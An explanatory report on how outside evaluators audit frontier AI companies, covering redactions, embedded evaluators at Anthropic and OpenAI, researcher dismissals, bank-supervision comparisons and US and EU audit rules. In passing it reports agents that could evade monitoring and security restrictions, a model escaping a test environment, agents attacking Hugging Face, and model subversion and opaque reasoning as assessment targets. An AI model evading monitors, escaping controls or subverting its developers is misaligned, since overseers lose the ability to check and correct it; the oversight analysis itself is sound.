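Announcing that a review was abandoned could discourage some developers from starting one. A company that is unsure of its model might prefer no review to an abandoned one on record. A law requiring every developer of powerful models to commission a review would remove that choice. Without such a law, evaluators have to decide whether letting reviews end unannounced would bring in enough additional reviews to justify the loss of information.

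### What evaluators can say about their own limits

An evaluator that has agreed to redactions can still tell readers that material is missing. It is more useful to add whether that material affected the conclusions, and most useful to describe it as well. Lucas Sato of METR did this for METR's report on OpenAI's GPT-5. The redactions covered details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report that METR had shared with OpenAI. Sato said that none of them affected METR's conclusions.

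For its November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. It warned that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove.

Under its published principles for all assessments, SecureBio tells readers which versions of a model it tested, how long it had access to them, who paid, and whether it had too little access to judge any relevant ability or safeguard. It shows developers its reports before publication so that they can identify confidential business information, but says they have no authority to redact results to hide a model's performance or an unfavourable finding. If SecureBio redacts anything, it says whether this materially affects its conclusions. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo Research's terms with OpenAI also rule out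 redacting a finding simply because it is unfavourable.

SecureBio also publishes its own report or statement alongside the developer's, so that nobody takes its findings out of context, and issues corrections when it finds a mistake or changes its mind. However, it promises this only for results "where public disclosure is appropriate", which leaves it room to publish nothing. According to Reuters, SecureBio is one of the evaluators that need Anthropic's approval to publish, so its position there is weaker than its principles might suggest.

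The Canadian institute's proposals aim more to help readers interpret a result. The institute asks evaluators to state the purpose of a test, the method, the exact model and settings, any conflicts of interest, and how uncertain the result is. It points out that if a model answers 83 out of 100 questions correctly, the model's score on similar questions could plausibly be anywhere from 74% to 89%, so a rival that scored 87 is not necessarily better. None of this information reveals a trade secret or helps a criminal, so a developer would have little excuse for redacting it.

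A ban on redacting unfavourable findings is hard to enforce because a finding can be both unfavourable and confidential. Suppose an evaluator learns that an unreleased model escaped from its test environment by exploiting a weakness in the company's software. The company could honestly say that describing the weakness would help hackers, but it would also be glad to keep the escape quiet. The evaluator could offer to report the escape without explaining how it happened. If the company objected even to that, readers could not judge who was right without seeing the passage, so the agreement would need to name someone outside both organisations to read it and decide.

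## What changes when evaluators work inside the company?

An outside reviewer usually sees only what the developer sends. An embedded evaluator works inside the company for weeks or months, with access to internal systems, and may find things that nobody thought to send. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to host embedded evaluators in the autumn of 2026, but on very different terms.

### Promises and proposals

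According to thezvi, on 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding independent evaluators, and Sam Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would match this. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Altman promising "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems.

Employees of a technology company can usually search its message channels, read documents that nobody selected for them, and ask a colleague why a test was cancelled. But OpenAI also said that month that developers and assessors should agree on scope and access before testing begins, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. That is hard to reconcile with an employee's freedom, because an evaluator who notices something odd in a log may have to negotiate a wider scope before following it up.

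In their open letter, evaluators asked for control of their findings and protection from retaliation, such as losing access after an embarrassing report. A separate letter of 18 September opposed evaluators with business ties like Accenture's.

Reuters reported that on 14 October METR proposed that developers let evaluators interview staff in private, publish promptly, and tell readers about redactions and limits on access. METR had had problems with all of these. It had interviewed only one Anthropic employee before publishing its 2025 review, had published its reviews after the models were released, and had accepted terms at OpenAI that summer that stopped it from disclosing redactions on its own authority.

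### A three-week trial at OpenAI

Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes the trial those terms came from. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each had one researcher working at OpenAI. The two could read internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI had someone accompany them on site, and they worked on OpenAI devices that never left the premises.

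METR and Redwood found several new ways in which OpenAI's agents could have escaped its monitoring or security restrictions. A tester who can only send questions to a model would probably not find these flaws, because they are in the software around the model. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected its live safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified the fixes. OpenAI was also expanding the monitoring system during their work, and they assessed it only as it stood on or before 21 July.

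OpenAI received a 61-page report, and on 22 October the public got a broad summary, which OpenAI had the right to redact. METR and Redwood said they expected future evaluations to be more transparent.

The trial shows that two people with access to the code can find faults a developer has missed. But someone who reads only the summary can't judge how serious the faults were, or whether OpenAI's staff should have found them earlier.

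### Anthropic's agreement with METR

Anthropic announced a much broader arrangement on 15 October. It gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams, Reuters reported. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about its risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can dispute these publicly as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material.

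According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic also encourages its employees to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues who work on alignment (making models pursue the aims their developers intend). This may matter more than the laptops, because evaluators searching on their own have to know what to look for, while a helpful engineer can tell them which project has been going badly.

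Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture (the models' internal design) remain off limits. Anthropic considers architectures especially likely to leak, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

Excluding customer data does little to hinder METR, since most of the questions about sabotage or automated research don't depend on it. Excluding information about architecture could hinder it a lot, because a new design could remove much of the written reasoning that evaluators rely on. The Wall Street Journal reports that in the summer of 2026, some employees of AI companies discussed efforts to develop more opaque models that could reason for longer while writing down fewer steps. If Anthropic adopted such a design, METR's team could notice that the models were writing less, but it might get no warning and not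 know why.

The METR agreement is the top level of a three-tier system:

- In the lowest tier, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- In the middle tier, they receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge in public.
- In the highest tier, they have access much like an employee's, with publication rights similar to those of the middle tier.

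METR is so far the only evaluator in the highest tier. SecureBio is in the lowest, and Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and better publication rights after its current review. This is a sensible way to build trust with a newcomer, but Anthropic would be deciding whether to promote SecureBio just after reading what SecureBio wrote about Anthropic. A fixed standard, such as two completed reviews without a leak, would give SecureBio less reason to soften its criticism.

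### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. OpenAI said the agreements fulfilled its commitments under the White House accord. thezvi welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the terms fell well short of Altman's September promise.

Apollo has published the most detailed terms. It will assess four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions, that strong tests do not provoke models into doing so, that models have not tried to do so during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it if they did. Apollo will publish one report on training incentives and another on the remaining questions, and will list anything it could not assess.

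METR's work at OpenAI is narrower than its work at Anthropic. It will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. Within that run, METR can set its own priorities. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader survey of misaligned behaviour. METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents. The two have provisionally agreed on a further assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, but they have not agreed on the assessment's scope.

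Transluce will examine whether OpenAI's alignment tests are good enough and broad enough. Goodfire will look inside models to help monitor and debug training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. thezvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work. Goodfire's findings could make the models safer, but the public is less likely to learn from them whether OpenAI's safety claims are true.

Public accounts leave some of the terms unclear:

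| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | Goodfire at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six | Six | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Duration | Unclear | Four months | Unclear | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 | Unclear |
| Scope | Anthropic's models, risks, incidents and safety practices | Four claims about subversion | Misbehaviour in one large training run | Quality and coverage of alignment tests | Monitoring and debugging of training |
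| Systems and data | Similar to Anthropic's risk teams, without customer data, privileged material or architecture | Selected models, code, training data and monitoring records | Model checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Selected models, tests, results and safety case documents | Model internals |
| Employees | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Only staff OpenAI has approved | Unclear | Researchers who can provide context | Unclear |
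| Redaction and publication | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can dispute in public | Two reports; OpenAI can redact confidential evidence, but not a finding just for being unfavourable | Can publish findings; redaction terms unclear | Cannot publish results about internal-only models | Will publish some findings |

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says none of the four assessors at OpenAI can read employees' internal Slack messages. Von Arx told NPR that only two of them even seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. thezvi adds that none of them is responsible for checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. That is a serious gap, because staff under pressure can ignore even an excellent procedure described in a safety document.

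OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also says it is giving assessors some of its most sensitive tools and models. A narrow assessment with good data can be more useful than a broad one with poor data. A few years ago, no outsider would have had METR's access to records of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, but the arrangement still isn't what Altman promised.

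### Approved interviewees and attestations

Apollo can discuss confidential matters only with employees OpenAI has authorised, though it can propose names. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

Such a rule could hide incidents like one from earlier in 2026. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026) reports that, months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, two employees warned senior executives by email that the company was not adequately monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible to keep the release on schedule, and they added no new security measures. The two employees spoke to reporters anonymously because they did not have permission to speak.

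An embedded evaluator with no access to email or Slack would have needed to meet one of those two people to learn that staff had predicted the problem and executives had dismissed it. If neither was on the approved list, the evaluator could have read all the test records and still not found out. Frenkel and colleagues relied on messages they had seen and on the employees' description of what followed, so this is one side's account. An evaluator with the right access could have asked the executives for their side.

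Apollo can publish information from a conversation with an employee only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer says that the team switched off a monitor for a week because it was slowing down their work. Apollo could ask OpenAI to confirm this, or look for a gap in the monitor's records. If OpenAI refused and Apollo could not verify the claim independently, Apollo could not publish it. It could still say that OpenAI had declined to give an attestation, and explain how that limited its conclusions.

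This protects OpenAI from rumours, and engineers sometimes misunderstand what another team has done. Apollo's right to report a refusal also gives OpenAI more reason not to refuse. But a reader who learns only that OpenAI "declined an attestation about monitoring" cannot tell whether the monitor was off for an hour or a year.

The request could also expose the engineer. According to Infobae, Apollo must keep a record of its formal conversations with staff. If OpenAI can see that record, and Apollo asks about a switched-off monitor the day after speaking to three people, OpenAI will suspect those three. Apollo could reduce the risk by waiting and asking about several subjects at once. Private interviews, which METR has proposed, would help more.

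### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, which gave its staff a reason to worry about such conversations. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

The Wall Street Journal reports that OpenAI suspected the three of leaking details of its model designs to an outside safety researcher. Company investigators told Balesni that the researcher was Ryan Greenblatt, who had worked on the Hugging Face investigation under contract to METR. OpenAI's security team asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had set their Signal messages to Greenblatt to disappear. OpenAI fired the three a week later.

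All three deny sharing confidential information outside the company. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, and gave no details of what he had said or when. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in a post that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces. Balesni said he had given Greenblatt a proposal for keeping models' reasoning readable, with company secrets removed, after OpenAI authorised him to discuss it. Wang said OpenAI had accused her of repeatedly opening an executive's email. She said she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove her access, and had opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it.

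OpenAI said the three researchers had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that it had not fired them for raising safety concerns. Its research leaders wrote that the breach went beyond what the three had described in an open letter, according to a statement printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. OpenAI told The Wall Street Journal that it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. It also said it had no problem with Wang's access to the email account itself. Greenblatt denied giving confidential information to reporters.

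Nobody outside OpenAI can tell who is right, because the company has not published its evidence. If one of the three did leak model designs, most companies would have fired that person too. But their former colleagues have to decide what to say to an evaluator without knowing exactly which rule the three broke. Korbak said colleagues had become afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. According to Formosa Deportiva, Balesni wrote that they worried about searches of their personal phones. Both men were passing on what others had told them, and neither is neutral, so it is unclear how many employees are afraid.

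Even a little fear among employees could make an evaluator much less likely to learn of a fault. Suppose five employees know about one, and each has a 30% chance of mentioning it to an evaluator. The chance that at least one mentions it is 1 − 0.7^5, or about 83%. If fear cuts each person's chance to 5%, the overall chance drops to about 23%. If the company also lets the evaluator interview only one of the five, it drops to 5%. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that colleagues don't influence one another, but it illustrates why an evaluator benefits from being able to reach many people, even if most of them say nothing.

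Korbak wants companies to set clear rules for how staff can deal with auditors. A useful rule would name the few subjects that staff cannot discuss and promise not to punish anyone for discussing the rest. Anthropic's instructions are closer to this, since they tell staff to share information with METR except in certain categories. METR's team could report on whether staff trust those instructions.

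### The dispute between Apollo and OpenAI

Less than a month after the agreements, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said publicly that OpenAI was not giving its evaluators the access it had promised. According to Infobae, which relays TechCrunch's early December reporting, Meinke wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the assessment to cover only part of one model's training.

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the access OpenAI initially planned to give. Chen said evaluators had access to the company's largest training run so far, along with transcripts, monitors and contact with staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. He was disappointed by what he saw as an attempt to influence decisions during ongoing talks.

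Both descriptions could be accurate, because the run Chen described is a reinforcement learning run, which is one part of a model's training. Chen stressed the run's size and importance, while Meinke was pointing to how much lies outside it.

Transcripts from one training run could help show whether that run rewarded subversion. They would provide little evidence about whether earlier stages of training did, and almost none about whether models had attempted subversion during internal use, when employees work with finished or nearly finished models. If Meinke's description is right and OpenAI doesn't widen the access, Apollo will have to leave at least one of its four claims unassessed.

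Nightingale similarly concluded in a memo that Apollo's access is insufficient for what it has to check, and predicted that Apollo would probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion. Nightingale had already criticised the programme when OpenAI announced it, so its pessimism is unsurprising, but its argument rests on the mismatch between the claims and the data.

From the start, OpenAI's agreement with Apollo restricted the evaluators to agreed claims and specific models and periods. It also lets OpenAI withhold information for reasons of technical feasibility, security or intellectual property, according to UA.News' *OpenAI залучить шістьох дослідників Apollo для оцінювання безпеки ШІ*. OpenAI cannot withhold information merely because it is unfavourable. So the argument may depend on which models and periods the two sides agreed on, and the contract is not public.

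Neither side has publicly identified a request that OpenAI refused, and OpenAI has not said which part of Meinke's statement was wrong. METR, Goodfire and Transluce declined to comment to TechCrunch or did not respond. Transluce had said at the outset that its own assessment was not comparable to employee-level access. Nobody has announced a date for Apollo's final report, and it is unclear whether OpenAI has widened Apollo's access since the argument.

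Meinke's complaint shows that an embedded evaluator can criticise its host while still working there. Readers learned about the limits in December, when OpenAI could still act on them, rather than from an appendix months later. Whether Apollo is penalised for speaking up, for example by losing a second assessment, will influence how frank the other three are.

### What METR learned from deeper access to Anthropic

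None of the evaluators in the October and November programmes appears to have published a full assessment by early December. The best available evidence of what they might find is METR's 5 November report on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. According to ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said this work began well before the embedded programme and was separate from it. But METR spent 11 weeks on it and had far more internal data than an ordinary reviewer gets.

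METR's May review of an earlier Anthropic report on the same subject gives a rough comparison. METR could show then that a survey of 16 employees was poor evidence, but it had little to replace it with. In the autumn, it had benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and research efficiency, internal surveys, and about 15 interviews with important staff. thezvi quotes METR's estimate that scores on Anthropic's main capability index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

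The internal scores also let METR check what employees said about their own productivity. Those using Anthropic's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR put the real acceleration of research at about double and said the surveys were hard to interpret, so someone with only the surveys might have overestimated it.

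Of Anthropic's own documents, the August risk report contrasts most sharply with METR's findings. Anthropic had set a threshold at which AI would speed up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one, and in August it said that its models had not reached it, according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. METR found that by October the company was moving at about that pace. The two documents cover different dates, so Anthropic could have been right about its July models and passed the threshold later. After reading METR's report and Anthropic's policy, Cotra wrote that the company appeared to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration", according to thezvi.

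Anthropic had already disclosed part of the trend in the system card for a Haiku model, which put the acceleration at about 1.7 times, close to METR's 1.9. METR's larger contribution was to explain the acceleration. It ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and estimated that AI itself was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*. METR also included three internal models that had finished training between July and October. thezvi points out that with only the public models, one could still argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise continued at its old rate.

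Time mattered as well as access. METR looked for bottlenecks that might slow progress over the next 12 months and saw no evidence of significant ones, but it said its understanding had changed several times as it received more detailed information. A reviewer who stopped after two weeks would have published a view that METR later abandoned.

The access still had limits. The interviews covered only subjects that Anthropic had set in advance or agreed with METR, and these excluded particularly sensitive topics. In a few cases Anthropic refused to provide relevant data. It had also kept the right to remove any non-public information, and it used that right to make heavy redactions.

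The October agreement allows only narrow categories of redaction. McCandlish justified the earlier redactions by saying the removed material might help others go faster, which may not be a sufficient reason under the new terms. The first report from METR's embedded team will test this. If Anthropic again removes most of the important evidence, the categories are wider than they sound.

### The comparison with bank examiners

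Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners permanently inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks the comparison works against Anthropic. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Krell says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Large banks get teams of resident examiners, rotating staff and methods that regulators have refined over decades. Krell also warns that employee-level access brings an employee-level volume of documents, so six people would spend most of their time keeping up with them.

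Bank examiners differ from METR more in legal power than in numbers. Under American law, an examiner can investigate all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. The regulator can then fine the bank, order it to stop a practice or remove an executive. A bank can also show its examiners legally privileged documents without losing the privilege, whereas Anthropic keeps such documents from METR. METR is at Anthropic by invitation, and if an executive refuses to answer a question, it can complain in public or leave. In September, NPR described the relationship between evaluators and AI companies as a "lopsided power dynamic".

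METR can publish its conclusions, which gives it one advantage over bank examiners. Examiners' reports on individual banks are confidential, and the bank generally cannot release them, so the public has to trust the regulator to act on what it finds. METR cannot force Anthropic to do anything, but investors, legislators and rival researchers can read what it concludes.

Even large teams of embedded evaluators with legal powers can lack important information and fail to properly examine what they have. In 2012 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, one of America's main bank regulators, had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan Chase when traders in its London office lost more than $6 billion. In *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), a Senate subcommittee found that the bank had left important information about the trades out of its reports to the regulator, and that examiners had failed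 to follow up on repeated breaches of risk limits that the bank did report.

Krell's point about numbers is weaker if team size is measured against the size of the company. JPMorgan had roughly 260,000 employees, about 4,000 for each of those examiners. At that rate, six evaluators could cover a company of 24,000. Thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* reports that Wang, one of the researchers fired, guessed that 1,386 signatures on a petition represented 8% to 10% of staff at all the leading AI labs, which would put their combined staff at about 14,000 to 17,000. But agents now do much of the work inside an AI company and produce far more text than people do, so counting employees understates how much METR has to read.

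Examiners who spend a long time inside a company may also come to sympathize with the people they examine. After the financial crisis of 2008, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why its supervisors had not done more to prevent it. Beim's 2009 report described a culture in which examiners deferred to banks and to their own superiors. One supervisor told Beim's team that examiners began to side with the bank within three weeks of arriving. If that is typical, four months at OpenAI is long enough for evaluators to begin siding with the company.

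The report relied on interviews and did not compare resident examiners with visiting ones. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2014), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, have better data on a related question. Federal and state supervisors took turns examining the same American banks on a schedule the banks did not choose. Federal supervisors lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as state supervisors, although both applied the same rules. The economists linked the difference to the weight state supervisors gave the local economy and, to some extent, to their smaller resources. They found no evidence that state supervisors were lenient because they hoped for jobs at the banks.

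This shows that an examiner's loyalties can affect a rating, but not that living alongside bankers creates those loyalties. The same method could work for AI. If METR and another qualified evaluator alternated at Anthropic on a fixed schedule, readers could see whether one was consistently more lenient and whether either became more lenient the longer it stayed.

American regulators also take simple precautions to keep examiners from growing sympathetic to the banks they oversee. They move lead examiners to a different bank every few years, and the law bars a senior examiner from taking a job at a bank for a year after leaving the regulator. No such law covers an evaluator who spends six months inside Anthropic and then applies to work there, but METR could require the same one-year wait in its employment contracts.

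## What independence do laws and standards require?

METR works inside Anthropic because Anthropic invited it. In Illinois, a law the governor signed on 6 July 2026 will require the largest developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that similar laws in California and New York do not require this.

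### Who has to accept an outside reviewer?

The European Union published its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Signing is voluntary and gives a developer a way to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. Signatories to the safety chapter agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate models that could cause harm on a very large scale. A developer may skip this evaluation if the model is about as safe as, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. The developer may also skip it if an early search, such as a public call lasting 20 business days, finds nobody suitable. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The second exception is sensible while experts are scarce, but a developer might also find nobody because it offered too little time or access.

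Under the AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a model itself and appoint independent experts to do the work, so the developer does not pick them. No American rule discussed here includes this power.

California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) and New York's RAISE Act (effective January 2027) rely on disclosure. A large developer must publish its approach to catastrophic risk and report how involved outside evaluators were in assessing each new model. It can still release a model if no outside evaluators were involved. Neither law has an equivalent of the Illinois audit, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

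The US federal government has relied on voluntary arrangements. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes an executive order that set up a voluntary regime for frontier models. The White House accord of September 2026 is also voluntary, so its six signatories can legally break their promise to use an outside auditor.

The table includes SB 813, a California law of September 2026 about the auditors themselves.

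| Rule | Is outside review compulsory? | Who appoints and pays? | Which conflicts are barred? | What access is guaranteed? | What must be published? | Penalty for a false statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | For signatories, with exceptions | The developer | Evaluators must be independent | "Appropriate" access, which the Code does not spell out | Summaries of the developer's safety documents, where needed to manage the risk | Developer: up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act. Evaluator: none in the Code |
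| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, yearly from 2028 | The developer | A financial interest in either direction; fees that depend on results | Materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit | A summary and a redacted audit report | Developer: up to $1 million, then $3 million. Auditor: none in the Act |
| California SB 53 | No | The developer, if it uses anyone | None | None | Risk summaries and the extent of outside involvement | Developer: up to $1 million. Evaluator: none |
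| New York RAISE Act | No | The developer, if it uses anyone | None | None | Much the same as in California | Developer: up to $1 million, then $3 million. Evaluator: none |
| California SB 813 | No | The client | State criteria must address operational dependence and fees that depend on results | None | The state's criteria for auditors | Developer: none. Auditor: may lose its state designation |
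| White House accord | No | The developer | The auditor is supposed to be independent | Whatever each contract gives | Whatever each contract allows | None in law |

### The Illinois audit

The Illinois bill passed the state Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). The audit duty applies to companies that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These companies don't have to be based in Illinois. Crowell & Moring interpret the law as covering any developer whose models people in the state can use.

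The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to report whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any important deviations and assess the company's internal controls. The report must name everyone who worked on the audit, disclose their conflicts of interest, and describe the methods used and the kind of information the auditor reviewed. The lead auditor must sign it. QinetiQ endorsed the Nimrod safety case without reading any of BAE's reports, which would have been hard to justify if it had been required to list what it had reviewed.

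The Act bars a developer from hiring an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, and from making the fee depend on the audit's result. It does not define "financial interest". The rule would clearly exclude Accenture if it owned Anthropic shares, but a lawyer could argue either way about a firm that earns money by helping customers install Claude. The Act also does not limit how long an auditor can serve one client or stop an auditor's staff from taking jobs at the company afterwards.

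The developer chooses the auditor and can choose a different one next year. It could also dismiss an auditor in the middle of an audit that was going badly. The duty to publish starts when the developer receives a report, and nothing in the Act requires it to tell the public about an auditor who left before finishing. The developer would still need a report from somebody, but it could look for a more lenient auditor.

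The Act gives the auditor all "materials" reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of the documents the company has published. It does not mention interviews with employees or make clear whether a working copy of a model counts as material. Access to employees could matter, because in an earlier review METR learned from an OpenAI researcher, not from a transcript, that the company had trained some agents to collaborate.

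The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. It may redact trade secrets and anything whose disclosure would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive the redacted copy. The Act exempts any unredacted copies they hold from freedom-of-information requests, but no clause requires the developer to supply one, so officials may be unable to check the redactions.

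The Act penalizes developers but not auditors who sign false reports, although other laws, such as those against fraud, might apply to auditors. The maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million, which is 0.2% of yearly revenue for the smallest company covered and a much smaller share for the largest. A developer is not liable for a false statement about catastrophic risk if it made the statement in good faith and had reasonable grounds.

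### California's designated auditors

On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405. According to CIO Dive, AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity.

Under SB 813, California will designate some auditors as "independent verification organizations". The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria. The agency must consider whether an auditor has enough technical expertise, is independent of the client's operations and management, and reaches its conclusions free from the client's control. An auditor may charge the client market rates. The agency must also write procedures for withdrawing a designation that cover misrepresentations in audit reports, conflicts of interest and lapses in cybersecurity.

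Developers don't have to hire one of these organizations, but the law gives them a reason to, because a court hearing a lawsuit over harm from an AI system can consider a completed audit, though the audit does not settle the case. This also gives developers a reason to prefer an auditor who is easy to satisfy, so a good deal depends on whether California is willing to withdraw designations.

Illinois will therefore require developers to undergo audits but will not license the auditors. California will license auditors, but using them will be voluntary. Although neither state requires it, a developer could meet Illinois's requirement by hiring an auditor designated in California, who would have something to lose by signing a false report.

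### AVERI's four levels of assurance

Illinois auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but hardly any exist for frontier AI. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal that AVERI published with dozens of co-authors in January 2026, says that no universally accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria exist. It proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can justify. Some of the co-authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could gain work if audits became common, but the proposal says plainly how little the cheaper audits prove.

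| Level | Time and access | What an auditor might conclude | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; questions to several versions of a model, plus some internal information | "We found no evidence that this system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack" | Abilities that need skilled prompting; staff who ignore written policy; any deliberate concealment |
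| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; some access to model internals, plus training logs, safety cases, incident records and interviews | "We reproduced the company's tests, and it followed its own release procedure" | Problems in whatever the auditor did not sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to models, staff and relevant internal messages, with continuous monitoring | "The company carried out no undisclosed training run above the agreed size" | Elaborate deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
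| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, hardware inspections and several independent teams | "The company kept to the agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat" | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

The level measures confidence in the conclusion, which need not be favourable. An auditor could be highly confident that a company's safeguards are terrible.

At AAL-1 the auditor takes most of what the company says on trust. Such an audit could easily miss Anthropic's wrong answer about Opus 4's training, because the auditor would accept a formal statement about training. At AAL-2 the auditor would look at samples of the training logs. The auditor would also check that the model it examined is the one the company deployed. The UK AI Security Institute could not make a similar check on GPT-5.5's final safeguards.

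An AAL-3 auditor could examine any system or decision and would watch major decisions as the company made them. An AAL-4 auditor would assume that a rich and determined company is trying to cheat. The proposed uses include verifying an agreement between the United States and China, where neither side would accept the other's word.

In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* described AAL-1 as the peak of current practice. It recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. It estimated that, with heavy investment from companies and funders, AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but described both dates as uncertain. METR's arrangement at Anthropic looks closest to AAL-2. It cannot be AAL-3 because Anthropic keeps the architecture of its models off limits.

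The Illinois Act does not require auditors to state which of these levels applies to their audit. An informed reader of a 2028 report should still be able to work out which level it resembles from the auditors' description of their methods and information.

### Shares, fees and disclosure

*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends stricter rules for the lead auditor than for the rest of the team. A lead auditor should own no shares directly in the company under audit and should disclose indirect interests. Other members may own shares if they disclose them. The rule is looser for them because many of the people who understand frontier AI used to work for the developers and were partly paid in shares, and shares in a private company are hard to sell quickly. Excluding all of these people might leave too few auditors.

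Anthropic's ban on equity is stricter than AVERI's version. AVERI's version has a weakness, because a shareholder may also be the only person on the team who understands the model's internals, and the lead auditor would find it hard to overrule them.

An audit firm can also depend too much on one client's fees. In other industries, regulators and professional bodies often start to worry when a single client provides 10% or 15% of a firm's income. Frontier AI has so few clients that a specialist firm auditing all six signatories of the White House accord for equal fees would get about 17% of its income from each. The firm could reduce that share by auditing other businesses too, or the limit could be higher for AI. The proposal doesn't set a figure.

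Its remaining safeguards include:

- a waiting period for people who move between auditors and developers, in either direction;
- a strict separation between auditing a company and advising it;
- public registers of auditors' affiliations and financial interests;
- at AAL-3 and above, payment from someone other than the developer.

If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion from the refusal. Financial auditors already do something similar.

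The proposal also includes a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the one the United States created for accountants after Enron collapsed. It would inspect the auditors' work, sometimes by having a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access, and could revoke their credentials.

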